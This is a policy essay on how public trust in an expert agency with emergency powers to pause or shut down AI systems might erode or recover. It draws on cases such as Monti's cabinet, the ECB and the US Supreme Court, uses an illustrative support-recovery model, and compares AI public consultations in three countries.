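People's reactions to experts in power seem to depend largely on what the experts ask of them. Italians welcomed Mario Monti's cabinet, but many turned against it once he raised taxes and cut pensions. The first pandemic lockdowns were far more intrusive, yet trust in several governments rose because people could see the danger. Trust might also rise after an order to switch off AI systems that people relied on at work, if they were already frightened. If they were not, many might turn against the experts who gave the order, as Italians did with Monti.

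People don't necessarily object to experts having power. Papp and Nkansah's *When do citizens tolerate democratic violations?* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Hungarians rated how democratic different ways of governing in a pandemic were. They preferred scenarios in which public health specialists shaped policy, even if elected politicians had little say. Hungary's democracy had already weakened, which may have made experts more attractive, and health specialists are more familiar than AI specialists. Still, the result suggests that people would not object to an AI agency simply because experts ran it.

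There is less evidence that unpopular decisions destroy loyalty. The clearest case is the US Supreme Court since 2020, which issued a series of rulings that went against the same party's voters. But the Court had two centuries of history behind it, so it is not much like a new AI agency. In the experiments on state courts, a disliked abortion ruling lowered people's ratings of the court but not their loyalty to it.

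The CDC is a closer match because it is an expert agency whose advice shaped daily life in an emergency. Its ratings fell far and stayed low, but many Americans who rated it poorly still trusted its advice, so we don't know how much loyalty it lost.

A new AI agency would have little loyalty to lose. The damage would be more serious if it spread to elected government or to democracy itself, but the cases give only limited support for that fear. There is little sign that Monti's cabinet did lasting harm to either. The European Central Bank (ECB), however, seems to share much of its support with the EU. If people saw an AI agency as an arm of the government, the government would probably lose support when the agency did.

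### When decisions outpace recovery

The argument is strongest if AI makes governments take far more hard decisions in the same time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that AI systems' research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once the two were similar in size, progress would speed up sharply, and governments would have to respond to new weapons and new concentrations of power in quick succession.

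If AI sped up events, people would not think or learn any faster, and many institutions would keep to their old schedules, so they would have less time to respond. Forethought imagines the last century happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

Public attitudes would presumably also change at their usual pace. Anger at a decision might take a year to fade, as it did among Democrats after *Bush v. Gore*, but the next decision would come within weeks. Elections can restore trust by replacing the people in charge, but they would not happen any sooner. If developments came ten times as fast as normal, a four-year term would contain 40 years' worth of them.

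The stock equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose support starts at a baseline of 60 and each unpopular decision lowers it by 3 points. That is roughly how much support the Supreme Court lost nationally from the 2022 abortion ruling, if we spread the 7-point loss among Democrats over all adults. Suppose also that each year support recovers either 70% of the gap to the baseline, as after some one-off losses, or 10%, close to the ECB's rate after the debt crisis. These numbers are all assumptions, not estimates for AI.

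With six decisions a year, support has two months to recover between them. An annual recovery rate of *r* is equivalent to a two-month rate of 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/6), which is 0.18 for the fast rate and 0.017 for the slow one. The table gives the level of support just after the latest decision.

| Costly decisions | Recovery rate a year | After the first year's decisions | After three years' decisions | In the long run |
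|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.7 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| One a year | 0.1 | 57 | 52 | 30 |
| Six a year | 0.7 | 48 | 44 | 43 |
| Six a year | 0.1 | 43 | 13 | Runs out early in the fifth year |

The agency can make six decisions a year that reduce its support and still keep most of that support indefinitely if recovery is fast, but even one such decision a year eventually halves its support if recovery is slow.

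The speed at which an agency makes decisions has a limited effect on its support if the total number stays the same. Suppose an agency has to make six decisions that each reduce its support. With slow recovery, support ends at 46 if it makes one a year and at 43 if it makes one every two months. The difference is small because little support returns between decisions in either case. With fast recovery, support ends at 56 if it makes one a year and at 48 if it makes one every two months, but a year after the last of the rapid decisions it is back above 56. The main danger is therefore that AI brings more of these decisions and that the agency has to keep making them for years.

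The slow recovery rate may also be too pessimistic. The ECB's measured rate already reflects new troubles such as inflation, so subtracting the support lost to new decisions may count some losses twice. The calculation also assumes that every decision removes the same number of points. If each decision removed 5% of the remaining support instead of 3 points, support under six decisions a year and slow recovery would settle at about 15 rather than run out.

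How much legitimacy a series of orders uses up also depends heavily on whether the same people keep losing. Six orders that each hurt a different industry might therefore use up less legitimacy in the end than three that all put the same workers out of a job.

### What low support would change

Low trust makes people somewhat less cooperative, but it rarely makes them stop obeying. In *Does Political Trust Matter?*, Devine (2024) combined 61 studies, covering more than 3.5 million observations, and found that trust was weakly to moderately related to compliance, voter turnout and policy preferences. Those links may exaggerate the influence of trust, since people who already agree with a policy are likely both to trust the government and to comply.

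An AI emergency might also require less cooperation from the public than a pandemic does. A lockdown works only if millions of people change their behaviour, whereas an agency could pause a model by giving orders to one company and the data centres that run it. But to pause a model that people can download and run themselves, the agency would need cooperation from a great many users, some of them in other countries.

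Low public support would probably do more harm by encouraging politicians to interfere. A treaty limits what they can do to the ECB, but a legislature could abolish a new AI agency with an ordinary law, and companies that had lost money because of the agency's orders would have good reason to lobby for that. Chatham House draws a similar lesson from past crises, where responses fragmented or stalled when people contested the authority of those in charge.

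Even so, unpopular institutions can last a long time. Greek governments and the US Supreme Court have kept their powers despite low support. Monti stayed in office for months after losing most of his popularity, while Mario Draghi lost office while he was still popular. An expert government that depends on parties can fall because the parties quarrel, whatever the public thinks.

### Results, blame and the cost of doing nothing

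Experts who manage a crisis well might gain support instead of losing it. In Papp and Nkansah's experiment, Hungarians considered a country more democratic when infections fell or the economy improved, even if its government had broken democratic rules. They were also more willing to accept a postponed election when deaths were falling and the economy was growing, but they would not accept limits on free speech or assembly under any conditions. The ECB's record also suggests that results affect support, since unemployment seems to have mattered more than the disputed bond purchases.

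But when a government prevents a disaster, the public may never see evidence that it was right to act. *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) points out that theories of emergency rule usually justify drastic measures by the approval people give afterwards, once they have experienced the danger. If the government acts on a forecast and succeeds, people never experience it. People could judge the result if an AI agency stopped an attack in progress, but if it shut down a system that would have failed a month later, many would remember only the disruption.

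Secrecy makes this worse. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegating power to bodies such as central banks works because the delegators can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. Rost worries about a superintelligent AI governing people who can't follow its reasoning. Human experts who can't reveal what they know would create a milder version of the same problem, as the December 2026 announcement about weaknesses in cryptography did.

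Experts could lose more support by doing nothing than by acting. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an unpopular order is certain to lose them 3 points of support, while ignoring a warning loses them 30 if disaster follows. If the order would prevent the disaster, acting preserves more support on average whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%. But if nine out of ten warnings were false alarms, acting would lose as much support on average as doing nothing.

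The public might also blame someone other than the experts. Leaders of AI companies start with very little trust, so people may hold a company responsible for a shutdown that its own system made necessary. Politicians can take the blame too, as the parties that backed Monti may have done. A party's loss of support is easier to repair than an expert body's, because voters can replace the party. This is a reason to have a minister sign the most painful orders.

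An AI agency couldn't rely on others taking the blame for lost jobs. The public may blame the agency even if someone else ordered the measures that caused the losses, just as some people seem to have blamed the ECB for working hours they lost in the pandemic.

### Whether procedure wins over the losers

Elected bodies could authorise the experts' powers, limit how long those powers last and require the experts to publish their reasons. These procedures would reduce the loss of legitimacy only if they helped preserve support among people who dislike the decision. That is difficult because these people also tend to think the process was unfair.

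Suppose a public hearing makes opponents rate a decision 1 point fairer on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of fairness raises their willingness to accept it by half a point. If disliking the decision had lowered their acceptance by 2 points, the hearing would restore half a point, and three-quarters of the loss would remain.

Approval by a legislature seems to make little difference to public opinion during a crisis. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, surveyed more than 8,000 American adults early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied whether the president acted alone or a policy went through Congress, and found no effect on how people rated the policy. The result was the same where the pandemic was severe and among people worried about their own health. Party and ideology strongly predicted what people thought. Experiments in calmer times had found that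 Americans often react badly when a president bypasses Congress.

Authorisation can still matter. Lowande and Rogowski measured support for policies, and someone may oppose a policy just as much when Congress has voted for it but be readier to obey it. The Hungarians in Papp and Nkansah's experiment valued parliament's involvement, even if it only approved decrees afterwards, but they tolerated a government that acted without parliament when deaths were rising.

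Governments may be tempted to take advantage of that tolerance. *COVID-19 and Support for Executive Aggrandizement* describes how Britain's government passed a new law that let it act without parliamentary scrutiny, instead of using an existing emergency law that preserved oversight. Spain's government declared a "state of alarm", which, unlike a state of emergency, did not need parliament's prior approval.

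Weiss's remedy for the American states is a fast-track vote. Governors would still write emergency policy, but legislatures could quickly debate and approve it, instead of having to choose between accepting everything and ending the emergency. An AI agency could similarly issue an order immediately and send it to the legislature for a vote within days. Opponents would then know which politicians had supported the order and could vote against them at the next election.

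Time limits make harsh measures easier to approve but may not make them temporary. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, ran three survey experiments in 2016 that asked Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. Participants were more willing to approve the policy for a limited period when this appeared as a compromise between rejecting it and making it permanent. They were also more willing to extend a policy already in force than to approve the same policy for the first time.

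A time limit on AI emergency powers could therefore win over doubters at first and disappoint them later, when the legislature renewed the powers. If people felt the government had misled them, the renewal might reduce support more than an openly permanent law would have. Motsenok and colleagues did not test this, since they asked people whether they would approve a policy and did not study how opponents reacted once it was in force. In Hungary, people cared about an end date for emergency powers only when health and the economy were improving.

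Listening to people and explaining decisions to them look more promising. Political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his co-authors combined a survey experiment with a case study of a real decision. People accepted a decision more readily when politicians had listened to them or explained their reasons, and each of these raised acceptance more than following majority opinion did. They worked only if people believed that politicians had really paid attention, and those who disliked the outcome were reluctant to believe it.

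For AI, Abiri recommends stable published rules, reasons in plain language and an impartial review for anyone who wants to challenge a decision. An emergency agency could offer most of this even when it had to keep technical details secret. For example, it could explain what kind of harm it feared and which rule it was applying, and publish the evidence once the danger had passed. A company or hospital that lost access to a system could appeal to a judge with a security clearance.

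Letting people take part in a decision also makes it seem fairer to those who lose. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, analysed 12 experiments with 5,352 people in Sweden and the Netherlands. In all 12, people thought a participatory process fairer than a decision by elected representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. The experiments did not compare participation with decisions by experts, and people may think a process fair without accepting its result. An AI emergency would also leave no time for public participation, but the public could take part beforehand, when legislators decide which conditions trigger emergency powers and what the agency may then do.

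### How three governments consulted people about AI

Recent consultations on AI have attracted very few people. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how Australia, the United States and Colombia asked for public comments in 2023 and 2024. The American consultation was about open models, which anyone can download and run.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
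| Subject | Responsible AI | Open AI models | National AI roadmap |
| Time allowed | Two months | Five weeks | Just over a week |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| What officials did next | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group | Published a report that did not show how comments had affected it | Published the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure and content |

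That is about one submission for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or 1 million Americans. None of the governments made a sustained effort to reach people who don't already follow AI policy. The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but left it out of the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

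Australia did the most to involve people. Its efforts included 12 live events, one of them an online town hall with 345 participants. More people may have wanted to comment because the consultation coincided with the report of an official inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive and that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust. The first conclusion seems harsh on Australia, whose government linked particular public concerns to particular measures. The second is plausible but untested, because the study did not measure trust before and after a consultation. People do seem to expect little from consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people across its member countries think a government would be likely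 to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

Consultations on this scale could do little to prepare the public for emergency powers over AI. The people who would lose most from a sudden shutdown, such as workers and patients who depend on the system, will mostly not have heard of the consultations. A government could reach more of them by inviting a random sample of the public, or by going through unions and patients' groups. It would have to do so before an emergency, when few people have a reason to pay attention.
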